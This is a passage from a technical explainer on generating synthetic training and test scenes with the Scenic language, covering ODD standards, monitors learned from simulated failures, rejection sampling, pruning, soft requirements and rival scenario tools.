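    (Uniform(3, 4, 5), Range(0.25, 1)): 1
})
```

Two thirds of the scenes are dry, with any of six cloud types. The remaining third have rain and only cloud types 3 to 5. Each of those three types therefore appears in 2/3 × 1/6 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of all scenes, twice as often as each of the other three. Rain intensity is either zero or at least 25%, so the program never produces a light drizzle.

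Parts of a program that do not look like probabilities can also affect how often scenes occur. In the CARLA program, `Uniform` gives every road the same chance, whatever its length. If the map had only two suitable roads, one 100 m long and the other 1,900 m, half of the candidate scenes would be on the short one, although it makes up 5% of the total length. The junction requirement would then reduce that share, because it discards more of the candidates on the short road.

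The right weights depend on what the scenes are for. To find out how often its detector fails in service, a team needs weights from weather records and traffic counts. Equal weights would be better for comparing the four conditions, because they give about 1,000 rainy nights in 4,000 scenes instead of 80. The two programs differ only in the weather line, so it helps to keep that line separate from the rest.

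### Assumptions outside the program

A reviewer who reads the eleven or so lines of the CARLA program still cannot see everything that determines its images. Several assumptions are elsewhere:

- The simulator library's defaults can exclude scenes. If the library confines cars to the road, a car with two wheels on the pavement never occurs. Nor does the program require that the ego can see the other car, so some images may show an empty road.
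- The ODD covers two-lane roads in general, while the program covers those in one town. If none of them is steep, the detector never meets a car below the crest of a hill.
- A tractor on a country road is within the ODD, but it never appears if the simulator has no model of one.
- Some conditions have no parameter in the program, such as dirt on the lens or worn lane markings. They may be absent from the images, or they may appear there without anyone having chosen how often.

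An author can shorten the list by setting important defaults explicitly and recording the map and simulator version with the program. The last group is harder to handle because the author first has to realise that the condition matters.

### Standards for describing an ODD

Three standards aim to make ODD documents more uniform. The international one, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is still in its first edition. It sets requirements for a hierarchy of operating conditions and for the format of an ODD that uses it. PAS 1883, a taxonomy published by the British standards body BSI in 2020, informed the ISO standard. According to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), PAS 1883 is now a guidance document for the ISO standard, with more examples and without the content that the ISO standard has replaced. Definitions taken from the 2020 edition therefore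 need checking against ISO 34503.

The third standard, OpenODD, is meant for computers. ASAM (2025), an industry association for standards in vehicle development and simulation, released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. It specifies a data model with rules that include or exclude particular conditions. Users can write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in a spreadsheet or in ASAM's own scenario language, and convert it between these formats. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) lists OpenODD's three top-level categories: scenery, such as road types and infrastructure; environment, such as weather and lighting; and dynamic objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians. In a Scenic program, these correspond roughly to the map and its regions, the global parameters, and the objects.

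A shared vocabulary settles what people call a condition, but its limits may remain vague. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, cite an ODD language with a statement that ties a term to measurements:

```
DETERMINE light_rain WHEN
droplet_size < one AND rain_rate < 2
```

With such a definition, whoever wrote the CARLA program could check whether the soft-rain preset produces light rain. Torens and colleagues also point out that an ODD can contain terms that no sensor on the vehicle can check. Their example is a cobbled road, which a sensor might be unable to tell from concrete.

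Torens and colleagues come close to an automatic translation from an ODD to images. With their tool, an engineer builds one model of the aircraft and its surroundings, structured after ISO 34503. The tool exports scenarios and a YAML version of the ODD from this model. The YAML file is then converted into a monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the system is within its limits. In one of their two examples, a detector looks for other aircraft at altitudes of 10,000 to 15,000 feet, at speeds of 300 to 430 miles per hour, and with pitch and roll angles of up to 10 degrees either way. To train the detector, they sampled values for all the parameters in the ODD and rendered a scene from each set in the FlightGear simulator.

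Other projects cover different parts of the route. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with conditions from six layers of an ODD. Each combination of a behaviour bᵢ and a set of conditions ω defines a family of scenarios:

S(bᵢ, ω) = bᵢ ⊗ ω, with ω ∈ Ω₁ × ... × Ω₆

Here Ω₁ to Ω₆ are the possible values in each layer, and ⊗ stands for placing the behaviour in those conditions. The conditions also affect the pass mark. In poor visibility, for example, a car must keep a longer time to collision. The formula again contains no frequencies. The number of combinations grows quickly. For their runway, Torfah and colleagues coarsely divide five features into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions, and skid marks or none, which gives 6,144 combinations.

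*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) presents an open-source tool that turns abstract descriptions in ASAM's scenario language into simulations. Since an ODD can be written in the same language, the tool might one day connect ODDs to simulations, but so far it supports only highways. None of these projects converts an OpenODD file into a Scenic program, and no published converter seems to exist. Such a converter could translate names, ranges and exclusions, but it would need another source for the frequencies.

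### Learning the domain from simulated failures

Torfah and colleagues derive the ODD from a program, rather than starting with the ODD as in the approaches described so far. They take a broad scenario program, run the system in simulation, and learn from the results under which conditions the system can be trusted.

Their system is TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that looks at camera images and estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of the runway. A controller steers the aircraft according to this estimate. The specification requires the aircraft to come within 2.5 m of the centreline within 10 seconds and to stay there. The method has five steps:

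1. The runway program generates 500 simulated runs in X-Plane, with different weather, times of day and starting positions.
2. VerifAI records at each time step whether the run satisfies the specification.
3. The developers choose the features that the monitor may use. They must be measurable during real operation, so the weather and the time of day qualify. The camera images are a poor choice, because the network's reading of them is the thing in doubt.
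4. The software labels each moment by what happens shortly afterwards. It skips five time steps, which leave time to react, and looks at the next ten. The moment counts as safe if the aircraft satisfies the specification in at least eight of them.
5. A learning algorithm fits a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, to the labelled moments. The developers weighted the errors so that the tree would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real danger.

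The finished tree is the monitor. When it raises an alarm, control passes from the network to a safer controller, here a simple stand-in for a human pilot.

The first monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, even though most people would put these conditions at the centre of a written ODD. The aircraft's own shadow was causing the network to make errors. Alarms were much rarer under heavy afternoon cloud, when there was no shadow.

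Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. Skid marks were not among the monitor's features, so it could not respond to them. Torfah and colleagues added them and gave the monitor ten time steps of input at once. It then switched to the safe controller after ten steps on skid marks, and back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed them. The researchers illustrate the improvement with individual runs and do not give failure rates with and without the monitor, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

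The same group developed the idea further in 2022, with a formal definition of an ODD that a monitor can learn. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates it. Let σ be a sequence of observations, φ the specification, and d the number of time steps to look ahead. Then

σ is in the ODD if every run that produces the observations σ still satisfies φ after any continuation of d steps.

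The word "every" makes the definition strict. If two runs look identical to the sensors and one of them is about to fail, neither is in the ODD. Better sensors therefore enlarge the domain, even if the system itself stays the same. Without information about skid marks, even a perfect monitor would have to raise an alarm whenever the aircraft might be on them.

The 2022 method also improves the monitor in rounds. The software trains a first monitor, runs the system with it in simulation, and collects false alarms and missed failures. It then adds these counterexamples to the training data and retrains the monitor. The group tried the method on a driving case.

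Cluitmans tested a variant of it in three Scenic scenarios of increasing complexity, in which a moving car has to avoid a parked one and brakes when the monitor raises an alarm. In simple scenarios, very few runs ended in a violation and the alarm rate stayed stable. In more complex ones, the decision trees overfitted their training data and raised far too many alarms. This was a bachelor's thesis whose supervisor co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the test is small and not fully independent. Still, excessive alarms are a practical problem because operators tend to ignore a monitor that is always raising them.

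A learned ODD also applies to only one version of the system. After developers retrained TaxiNet on images from clear afternoons, the shadows stopped causing problems, so a monitor learned from the old network would raise false alarms. ASAM, however, wants an ODD definition to remain valid for a vehicle's whole lifetime. A team that updates its network regularly could keep the written ODD as the fixed target and learn a new monitor for each version.

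### What an explicit model leaves out

The skid marks illustrate a general objection to scenario programs, that an author can include only the conditions they think of. Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024) argue that a readable ODD is hard to write for systems with learned components, because the possible operating conditions may be infinite and nobody knows how each one affects the system. Torfah and colleagues partly agree, writing that a Scenic program is hard to define when the objects and agents around a system are largely unknown. They suggest learning assumptions directly from sensor data, but describe the work on this as very preliminary.

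The usual reply is that reviewers can see what a program leaves out. Anyone who reads the CARLA program can see that it includes no dusk scenes and no oncoming traffic, and can ask for both. To notice that a set of 4,000 real road photographs has no car at dusk, the same reviewer would have to look through all of them, and might not think to.

This reply is convincing for conditions that the program controls, but much less so for the rest. The runway program sets the time, clouds, rain and aircraft position. A reviewer could read the whole program and find nothing about skid marks, because they came with X-Plane's runway. The researchers discovered them by watching simulated runs fail, which was possible only because the simulator happened to draw them. If it had shown a clean runway, neither the review nor the learned monitor would have revealed the problem.

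## Drawing scenes from the program

Fremont and colleagues define the distribution behind a Scenic program by imagining that a computer runs it line by line, making a random choice at each distribution. Every possible run then has a probability, the product of the probabilities of its choices (or a density, if some of them are continuous). Discarding the runs that break a requirement, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, gives the distribution over scenes. Fremont and colleagues illustrate this with two lines:

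```
x = Range(0, 1)
require x > 0.5
```

The sampler rejects half of the runs, which leaves `x` uniform between 0.5 and 1. Writing `x = Range(0.5, 1)` without the requirement gives the same distribution but needs only one draw per scene, instead of two on average.

### Rejection sampling

Scenic produces scenes by rejection sampling, which follows the definition closely. Scenic's *Scene Generation* page gives the procedure for one scene:

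1. Decide which of the soft requirements apply to this scene.
2. Get values from an external sampler, if the program uses one. (VerifAI, for example, can choose values in the light of earlier test results.)
3. Draw a value for every distribution in the program.
4. Check the requirements. If any of them fails, discard the values and return to step 2.

Any noise from a `mutate` statement comes before the check, so the noisy scene has to pass.

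Let a be the acceptance rate, the probability that a candidate meets all the requirements. To produce a valid scene s at attempt k + 1, the sampler must fail k times and then draw s, which has probability (1 − a)ᵏ p(s). Adding this up over all k gives

p(s) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + ...] = p(s) / a

This is exactly the distribution that the program defines. The average number of draws per scene is 1/a. The sampler only needs to check whether a scene meets a requirement, so programmers can write requirements as complicated as they like.

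The method is reasonably fast if the program already places objects sensibly. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, every reasonable scenario needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds. Without that structure, the method is impractical. The earlier example of twelve cars with random headings needs about nine trillion draws per scene, which would take over three months at a million draws per second. The program for bumper-to-bumper traffic avoids this by placing each car 1 to 3 m ahead of the previous one and turning it by at most 5 degrees from the road.

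Scenic discards the whole candidate scene if any object fails, so rejection becomes more likely as objects are added. Under the default mutation noise, a car parked 0.5 m from the kerb crosses the kerb line in 31% of draws. If the simulator library forbids this, ten such cars all pass with probability 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%, and each scene takes about 41 draws on average. With the noise reduced to a fifth of the default, about 94% of candidates pass.

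By default, Scenic's `generate` function gives up after 2,000 attempts. The share of calls that end without a scene is (1 − a)²⁰⁰⁰:

| Acceptance rate | Calls that end without a scene |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 500 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |

The same program can therefore succeed on one run and fail on another. The user can raise the limit with the `maxIterations` argument.

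### How requirements change the declared frequencies

A requirement that kept rain and short gaps apart made rain rarer in an earlier example, and the same thing happens whenever a requirement is harder to meet under one condition than under another. Suppose a team wants fog in 20% of its images, and wants the other car to be close enough to see:

```
fog = Discrete({0: 4, 1: 1})
gap = Range(10, 50)
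require fog == 0 or gap < 20
```

Of 1,000 candidates, about 800 are clear and 200 are foggy. All the clear ones pass. In fog the gap must lie in the lowest quarter of its range, so only 50 foggy candidates pass. Fog makes up 50/850 of the output, or about 6%. In general,

output share = declared share × acceptance rate under that condition / overall acceptance rate

A user would not notice the problem from the running time, because the overall acceptance rate is 85% and the program needs fewer than 1.2 draws per scene on average.

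The team can correct the share by declaring fog at 50%. Of 1,000 candidates, 500 clear and 125 foggy ones then pass, so fog makes up 20% of the output. The team can also get this share without any calculation by using separate programs for clear and foggy scenes and mixing their images 80 to 20.

Neither correction changes which foggy scenes remain. Gaps average 15 m in the foggy scenes and 30 m in the clear ones, so a detector could score better in fog simply because the cars are nearer. To compare the two conditions fairly, the team would also have to limit the clear scenes to gaps below 20 m.

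Built-in requirements also shift frequencies, although they don't appear in the program. For example, a program might choose a car or a bus with equal probability and place it on a straight road 6 m wide, on which every vehicle must fit. A car 1.7 m wide fits if its centre lies in the middle 4.3 m of the road, and a bus 2.5 m wide fits if its centre lies in the middle 3.5 m. Buses therefore make up 3.5/(3.5 + 4.3), or 45%, of the vehicles in the output. This bias is small, but it grows on narrower roads. It is safest to count how often each important condition occurs in the finished scenes and not rely on the weights in the source code.

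### What a soft requirement guarantees

Fremont and colleagues suggest using soft requirements to ensure that a condition holds often enough in a training set, for example that at least 90% of the images show a car driving on the right side of the road. Scenic enforces `require[0.9] B` as a hard requirement with probability 0.9 and otherwise ignores it. Whether at least 90% of the images satisfy B depends on when the sampler makes this random choice.

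Let p be the number in the brackets, and r the share of scenes in which B would hold anyway, given the program's other requirements. If the sampler decides once for each finished scene, B holds in all the enforced scenes and in a share r of the others:

share with B = p + (1 − p) r

If it decides afresh at every attempt, enforced candidates survive only when B holds, while the others always survive. Out of all candidates, a share pr + (1 − p) survives, and B holds in a share r. The output therefore has

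share with B = r / (pr + 1 − p)

For p = 0.9, the results are very different when B is rare:

| r | One decision per finished scene | New decision at every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 9% |

With a new decision at every attempt, the guarantee holds only if r is at least p/(1 + p), which is about 0.47 for p = 0.9. Authors are most likely to use soft requirements for rare conditions, where r is well below this threshold.

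The descriptions of Scenic disagree on this point. The formal rules in the 2019 paper by Fremont and colleagues make the decision inside each run, then discard the failed runs and rescale the rest. That leads to the second formula, although the paper claims that its rules clearly ensure a probability of at least p. The procedure in the manual for version 2 makes the decision in step 1 and returns to step 2 after a failure, so it follows the first formula and keeps the promise. A user of any other version can test which formula applies with a three-line program:

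```
x = Range(0, 1)
ego = new Object at (x, 0)
require[0.9] x < 0.1
```

In 1,000 scenes, `x` should be below 0.1 about 910 times under the first formula and about 526 times under the second.

Even with one decision per scene, the number in the brackets is only a minimum share. To get a share of exactly q, where q is larger than r, the author has to set p = (q − r)/(1 − r). For q = 0.9 and r = 0.1, p is about 0.89.

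Two soft requirements can also contradict each other. For example, an author who wants the other car ahead of the ego in half the scenes and behind it in the other half might write two soft requirements, each with p = 0.5. Scenic enforces each one independently with that probability, so in a quarter of the calls it enforces both and can't find a valid scene. Choosing randomly between the two positions with `Uniform` gives the intended split.

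The limit of 2,000 attempts causes a further problem for very rare conditions. If r is 1 in 2,000, a call that enforces B finds a scene only 63% of the time, while a call that ignores B succeeds at once. A script that calls `generate` again after a failure also redraws the choice of whether to enforce B. The share of scenes with B then falls to 0.9 × 0.63 / (0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1), or about 85%, which is below the guaranteed 90%.

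### Requirements on moving scenes

Rejecting a static scene takes little computation, since Scenic has only drawn some numbers and checked some geometry, and the simulator has not started. Enforcing a requirement on how the scene develops, such as `require eventually ego in intersection`, takes much more. For a scenario with movement, the program yields an initial scene and a policy, which selects each agent's next actions from the history of the run. The effects of those actions depend on the simulator's physics, which Scenic does not model, so Scenic has to run the simulation to check the requirement. If the run breaks the requirement, Scenic discards it and starts again with a new sample.

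Let t be the time for checking one candidate scene, T the time for one simulation, and a₁ and a₂ the acceptance rates of the static and temporal requirements. Then

time per accepted run = (t/a₁ + T) / a₂

Suppose a check takes 10 milliseconds, a simulation takes 30 seconds, one scene in 100 passes the static requirements, and one run in 10 passes the temporal ones. Each accepted run then takes 310 seconds on average. A tenfold drop in the static acceptance rate would raise that to 400 seconds, while the same drop in the temporal rate would raise it to 3,100 seconds.

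The formula assumes that a failed run lasts as long as a successful one. A `require always` condition can fail early, because Scenic checks it at every time step and stops at the first violation. A `require eventually` condition can fail only when the scenario ends, so each failed run has to be simulated in full.

Scenic also discards a run if an agent starts a behaviour whose precondition does not hold, or if a behaviour's invariant, a condition that must hold throughout, fails. In one of Fremont and colleagues' examples, a car swerves off the road to avoid an obstacle, which breaks the lane-following behaviour's invariant that the car must stay on the road. The program catches the error and runs another behaviour that steers the car back, so Scenic does not discard the run.

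Temporal requirements, like static ones, change how often different kinds of runs appear. For example, requiring the ego to reach a junction favours runs that start near one. In a test, they can also hide failures, which is more serious, because the ego's movements may depend on the detector under test. If the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there and the car stops short of the junction, the run breaks the requirement, and Scenic discards the kind of failure the team is looking for. A requirement in a test scenario should therefore cover only things that the tested system can't influence, and anything expected of the system belongs in its specification.

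### Pruning

Scenic can raise the acceptance rate by removing parts of the sample space before it draws anything. The compiler builds a graph of how the program's random values depend on each other and searches it for certain geometric patterns. This is possible because Scenic bans random branching, so the graph is the same for every scene.

Pruning must not change the distribution of accepted scenes. A pruning method is sound if it never removes a point that could have led to a valid scene. If a position is uniform over a region and Scenic prunes the region with a sound method, the remaining points stay equally likely, so accepted scenes have the same frequencies as before. Fremont and colleagues describe four sound methods.

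Pruning by containment applies to an object that has a uniformly random position and must lie entirely inside some region, such as a car on a road. Let m be a lower bound on the distance from the object's centre to the edge of its bounding box. Scenic removes a strip of width m along the region's border and draws the centre only from what remains. This removes only invalid positions, because the bounding box contains a circle of radius m around the object's centre. If the centre is closer than m to the region's border, the circle crosses the border, and so does the box.

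On a straight road 6 m wide, with a car 2 m wide and 4.5 m long, m is 1 m, so pruning keeps only centre positions in the middle 4 m. If the car is parallel to the road, every remaining position across it is valid, and pruning raises the acceptance rate from 67% to 100%. A car at 10 degrees to the road takes up about 2.75 m of its width, so its centre must lie in the middle 3.25 m. Pruning then raises the rate from 54% to 81%, and the usual check rejects the remaining invalid positions.

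Pruning by orientation uses a map divided into polygons, each with a single traffic direction. Suppose a program requires a second car within 40 m of the ego, travelling in the opposite direction. For each polygon, Scenic finds all the others whose direction would satisfy the requirement, and keeps only the parts of the first polygon within 40 m of one of them. This removes the whole of a long one-way street that is far from any other road. If cars may deviate from the traffic direction by up to δ, Scenic compares polygons with a tolerance of 2δ, because both cars may deviate.

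Pruning by size removes places that are too narrow for a group of objects. In the bumper-to-bumper program, the cars in the outer lanes start 3.5 m to either side of the ego, so the group is at least about 7 m wide. A narrower polygon can't hold the whole group, so Scenic keeps only the parts close enough to another polygon for some of the cars to fit there.

Scenic added pruning by reachability when it introduced moving agents. If a car must enter a junction within T seconds and can't drive faster than S, it must start within a distance S × T of the junction. With 20 seconds and 15 m/s, that is 300 m. If the car also has to stay on the road, Scenic can measure the distance along the road, which excludes more starting points. This method can be the most valuable of the four because each starting point it removes might otherwise have required a whole simulation.

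Fremont and colleagues report that pruning could reduce the number of samples by a factor of 3 or more. A threefold reduction helps a program that needs 300 draws per scene, but a program that needs a million would still need more than 300,000.

### Faster checks and other samplers

The total time also depends on how long each check takes. The exact shape comparisons in version 3 are slow partly because the geometry library calls external tools, such as the 3D modelling program Blender, for several operations. The quick tests that Vin and colleagues run first avoid many of these calls. In computer graphics, a typical test of this kind puts a sphere around each object. If the spheres don't touch, the objects can't collide. To check visibility, Scenic sends rays only towards areas where they could hit the object, and the program's author can choose how densely to space them.

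Exact shapes can also raise the acceptance rate, because Scenic no longer rejects a scene just because two bounding boxes overlap.

Markov chain Monte Carlo is the main alternative to rejection sampling in probabilistic programming. It starts from a valid scene s and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as moving one car by half a metre. In the simplest version, it accepts the changed scene s′ with probability

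min(1, p(s′)/p(s))

and never accepts a scene that breaks a requirement. Over a long run, each scene should appear with the right frequency. Valid scenes often have other valid scenes close by, so the method could succeed where rejection sampling almost never finds one.

It has drawbacks for generating images, however. Successive scenes are similar, so a thousand of them may show the same street from nearly the same place. The scenes are also not independent, and the simplest confidence bounds on failure rates require independence. If a car may park at either kerb but not in the middle of the road, a chain that moves it in half-metre steps will never get it from one kerb to the other.

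Fremont and colleagues left these methods to future work. They point out that moving agents make standard techniques harder to apply, because the simulator's physics is a black box to the sampler. The `generate` function in version 3 still uses rejection sampling. This seems reasonable for most scenes, since a few hundred quick draws give an independent scene from exactly the right distribution.

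### When a program is too constrained

The clearest symptom of a low acceptance rate is a `RejectionException`, which Scenic raises when `generate` reaches its limit on attempts. The number of attempts per scene usually rises before that happens. `generate` returns this number with each scene, so it is easy to record. If 100 scenes take 40,000 attempts, the acceptance rate is about 1 in 400.

Scenic makes some simple checks for inconsistent built-in requirements before it samples, but it can't detect every impossible program. A condition such as `require gap == 20`, where `gap` is a continuous random value, has probability zero, so raising the limit on sampling attempts won't help. Writing `gap = 20` or allowing a tolerance avoids the problem.

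A program can also be too constrained and still run quickly. If pruning finds the only stretch of road on the map that meets the requirements, sampling is fast, but every scene has the same buildings in the background. Counting the different roads in the output would reveal this.

To find the cause, the author can remove the requirements one at a time and compare the number of attempts. The best fix is usually to build the condition into how the program places the object. In the appendix to their paper, Fremont and colleagues write `Car visible` even though the language already required every car to be visible, because stating it there helps guide the sampling.

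The Grand Theft Auto V library gives cars a field of view 80 degrees wide and 30 m deep, which covers about 630 m². If the roads on the map cover 200,000 m², a car placed at a random point on them is in view at most about once in 300 draws. `new Car on visible road` instead chooses a point on the visible part of the road from the start.

Unlike pruning, switching to `on visible road` can change the distribution of scenes. Suppose the ego can see 400 m² of road from a wide junction and 100 m² from a side street. When Scenic places the second car anywhere on the map and rejects it if it is out of view, candidates at the junction pass four times as often, so the junction appears four times as often in the output. With `on visible road`, the two places are about equally likely. The second version may well be what the program's author wanted, but the two versions produce different test sets, so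 switching from one to the other between tests could be mistaken for a change in the detector.

Other repairs are simpler. An author can remove impossible values from a range, which leaves the distribution unchanged if each remaining value is equally likely to pass. Placing objects relative to one another instead of independently prevents most collisions. A larger map may offer more suitable places.

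Users can also loosen a requirement, but they may then have to reject bad images by hand. Fremont and colleagues had to do this for Grand Theft Auto V because their map of the game's roads was imperfect and some cars ended up on pavements or central reservations. Manual filtering is the most wasteful form of rejection, since each discarded image has already been rendered. It also changes how often different scenes appear, as a requirement does, but the reviewer's rule is not written in the program.

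## Choosing a language or a generation tool

Scenic is one of many tools that turn a description into labelled images. Most fall into four groups, which differ in what the author controls. Driving languages describe traffic manoeuvres, and randomization libraries script a renderer directly. Procedural generators build objects and whole worlds from rules, while learned generators produce images or video with a trained network. Describing the same scene in several tools makes the differences easier to see.

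### One scene in three notations

The scene is a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van at dusk. With the map and the CARLA library already loaded, a Scenic program for it could read:

```
param weather = 'ClearSunset'

ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
van = new Car left of spot by 0.25,
    with blueprint 'vehicle.mercedes.sprinter',
    with width 2, with length 6
ped = new Pedestrian beyond van by (Range(-2, 2), Range(4, 6)),
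    with regionContainedIn None
require ego can see ped
```

The last specifier lets the pedestrian stand in the road, since the library normally keeps pedestrians on pavements and crossings.

The program's requirement only rejects scenes in which the van hides the pedestrian completely, so it doesn't ensure that the pedestrian is half hidden. If the ego is 15 m behind the van's centre and 3 m to its left, and the pedestrian is 0.5 m wide and 5 m beyond the van, about one candidate scene in eight passes. In those scenes, the visible part of the pedestrian ranges from a sliver to almost the whole body. The program also doesn't define "sunset", so its meaning depends on CARLA.

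The second version uses ASAM's scenario language, OpenSCENARIO DSL (DSL stands for domain-specific language). The syntax follows ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* and the chapters on *8.9 Movement modifiers* and *8.11 Environment actions*:

```
scenario hidden_pedestrian:
    ego: vehicle
    van: vehicle
    ped: person
    env: environment
    keep(van.bounding_box.length >= 5.5m)

    do parallel(duration: 1s):
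        env.assign_celestial_position(env.sun, elevation: -3deg)
        ego.drive() with:
            lane(2)
        van.remain_stationary() with:
            lane(1)
            position([10m..20m], ahead_of: ego, at: start)
            lateral(0.25m, measure_by: right_to_right, at: start)
        ped.remain_stationary() with:
            position([4m..6m], ahead_of: van, at: start)
            lateral([-0.2m..0.2m], side_of: van, side: left,
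                measure_by: center_to_left, at: start)
```

This version defines dusk more precisely, with the sun 3 degrees below the horizon. Under ASAM's *8.10 Environment actors*, an author can instead give a date, time and place, and the software calculates the sun's position from them. The program, however, describes the van only by its length, so a small lorry would also qualify. An author can name a 3D model, but under ASAM's *8.7 Physical object actors*, the way to find the model depends on the tool. The pedestrian stands close to the line of the van's left side, which makes partial occlusion likely, but the program sets no condition on what a camera sees. It also doesn't specify how often each distance between 10 and 20 m should occur.

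The third version uses BlenderProc, a Python library that controls the open-source 3D program Blender. With the street, van, pedestrian and sun already loaded, the main part is:

```
van.set_location([3, 15, 0])
ped.set_location([np.random.uniform(2.15, 2.3), 20, 0])
sun.set_rotation_euler([np.radians(88), 0, 0])
bproc.camera.add_camera_pose(camera_pose)
bproc.renderer.enable_segmentation_output(map_by=["instance"])
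data = bproc.renderer.render()
```

The camera is at the origin and looks along the second axis. Because the camera and the van are fixed, the author can work out "half" by hand. The line of sight past the van's front left corner, at (2, 18), is 2 × 20/18 = 2.22 m to the side at the pedestrian's distance of 20 m. If the pedestrian is 0.5 m wide, placing their center 2.15 to 2.3 m to the side leaves between 34% and 64% of their width visible.

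The code contains no kerb, lane or direction of traffic. The van looks parked only if the author's coordinates happen to match the street model, and on another street the author would have to recalculate every number.

With any of the three tools, a team can measure "half" in the finished image, provided that the renderer marks which pixels belong to which object. It renders each scene twice, once without the van:

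visible share = pedestrian's pixels with the van / pedestrian's pixels without the van

It then keeps only images with a share between, say, 40% and 60%. In the Scenic example, with the ego in the position described, about one in five accepted scenes would qualify, so each kept image would take about ten renders.

### Scenario languages for driving

Majumdar and colleagues introduced Paracosm in 2019 as a language for testing driving systems. Its programs describe road layouts, lighting and fog, and cars and pedestrians that react to the system under test. Paracosm is designed to spread tests evenly across the possible parameter values, regardless of how often those values occur in real traffic. It draws values for discrete parameters at random and uses quasi-Monte Carlo sampling for continuous ones, which follows a fixed formula to fill the range evenly.

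Evenly spaced test values leave smaller untested gaps than random draws, which helps if a detector fails only within a narrow band of distances. If a team runs 100 tests with distances between 10 and 60 m, the largest gap is about 2.6 m on average with random draws and 0.5 m with even spacing.

The Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL) came from Foretellix, an Israeli company that makes testing software. ASAM included its concepts in the 2020 plan for OpenSCENARIO 2.0, which ASAM (2022) released in July 2022 and now calls OpenSCENARIO DSL. "Measurable" refers to coverage, a record of which combinations of conditions the tests have reached. Suppose a team wants to test four distances, three speeds and three light conditions, or 36 combinations. A tool that always picks an untested combination needs 36 runs. If each run draws one of the 36 at random, covering them all takes on average

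36 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/36) ≈ 150 runs.

How often each combination occurs hardly matters for coverage, which may explain why the standard makes distributions optional. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) to version 2.2.0, the language has no built-in distribution function for parameter values. An author can link an external function, and ASAM's *Annex C* shows how to do this in C++ for normal, uniform and Poisson distributions. The annex is only informative, so a tool can conform to the standard without supporting its examples. Without such a function, the software picks a value from a range such as `[10m..20m]` by what the standard calls constraint resolution. As with logical scenarios, the same file could therefore produce very different data sets, so a team that needs failure rates has to keep its distribution functions with the scenario.

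OpenSCENARIO XML, ASAM's older and more concrete format, does have distributions, even though it describes precise manoeuvres. It stores the distributions in a separate file that points to the scenario. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* distinguishes stochastic distributions from deterministic ones.

The interval notation in OpenSCENARIO DSL also needs care. `speed(speed: [30kph..70kph])` picks one speed and holds it for the whole phase. `speed(speed_range: [30kph..70kph])` lets the speed vary during the phase, in a way the standard leaves to the tool.

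OpenSCENARIO DSL is most useful when the author cares about the outcome of a manoeuvre. One of ASAM's examples requires a car to finish a phase in the same lane as the tested vehicle and 1.5 to 2 seconds ahead of it, and the software has to find movements that produce this result. In Scenic, the author would write a behaviour that probably produces it, add a temporal requirement, and discard the simulations that miss it. The standard also lets the author choose whether the car reacts to the tested vehicle's actual movement or to where that vehicle would have been at constant speed.

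Companies have good reasons to prefer a standard to a research language. A car manufacturer may receive scenarios from suppliers, run them in several simulators, repeat some on a test track and show the results to a regulator. ASAM (2026) lists BMW, Bosch, Siemens, Volvo Cars, MathWorks and Tencent among the standard's authors, and auditors and regulators among its intended users. The standard predefines vehicles, people, weather and abstract roads, which ensures that tools can exchange scenarios, according to ASAM's *8.1 Domain model introduction*. It is also meant to support ODD definitions based on ISO 34503 (ASAM, *2 Normative references*, 2024). Scenic has no comparable group of companies behind it, so a manufacturer might reasonably hesitate to require it in a supplier's contract.

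Exchanging scenarios may take more work than this suggests. The standard calls the box around an object `bounding_box`, while *Physical object actors*, in the manual for Foretellix's Foretify software, lists a field called `bbox`. RoadLogic, the open-source tool for abstract OpenSCENARIO descriptions, supports only highways so far. *OpenSCENARIO Support* states that ScenarioRunner, CARLA's scenario tool, does not yet support some features of version 1.0 of the older XML format. Before choosing the standard, a team should run a few of its own scenarios in the tools it plans to use.

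### Randomization libraries

Randomization libraries give the author direct control of the renderer. Four well-known ones are:

| Library | Software it works with | Typical strength |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Omniverse Replicator | NVIDIA's Omniverse platform | Randomizing objects, materials and lights on every frame, with ready-made label formats |
| BlenderProc | Blender | Realistic light and materials from a short Python script |
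| Kubric | Blender for images, PyBullet for physics | Videos of moving objects with depth and motion labels |
| Unity Perception | The Unity game engine | Randomizing and labelling scenes inside a game editor |

Scenic concentrates on geometry and, as Fremont and colleagues point out, leaves the details of rendering to the simulator. In Blender, an author can change the roughness of the van's paint, the colour of the sky or the focal length of the lens. If a detector fails on wet, shiny cars, the failure is easiest to investigate with a randomization library.

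These libraries usually run inside an ordinary programming language, so a script can use a loop of random length or an `if` statement that depends on a random value, both of which Scenic bans. The script still defines a probability distribution, but a reader may have to follow the whole program to work it out.

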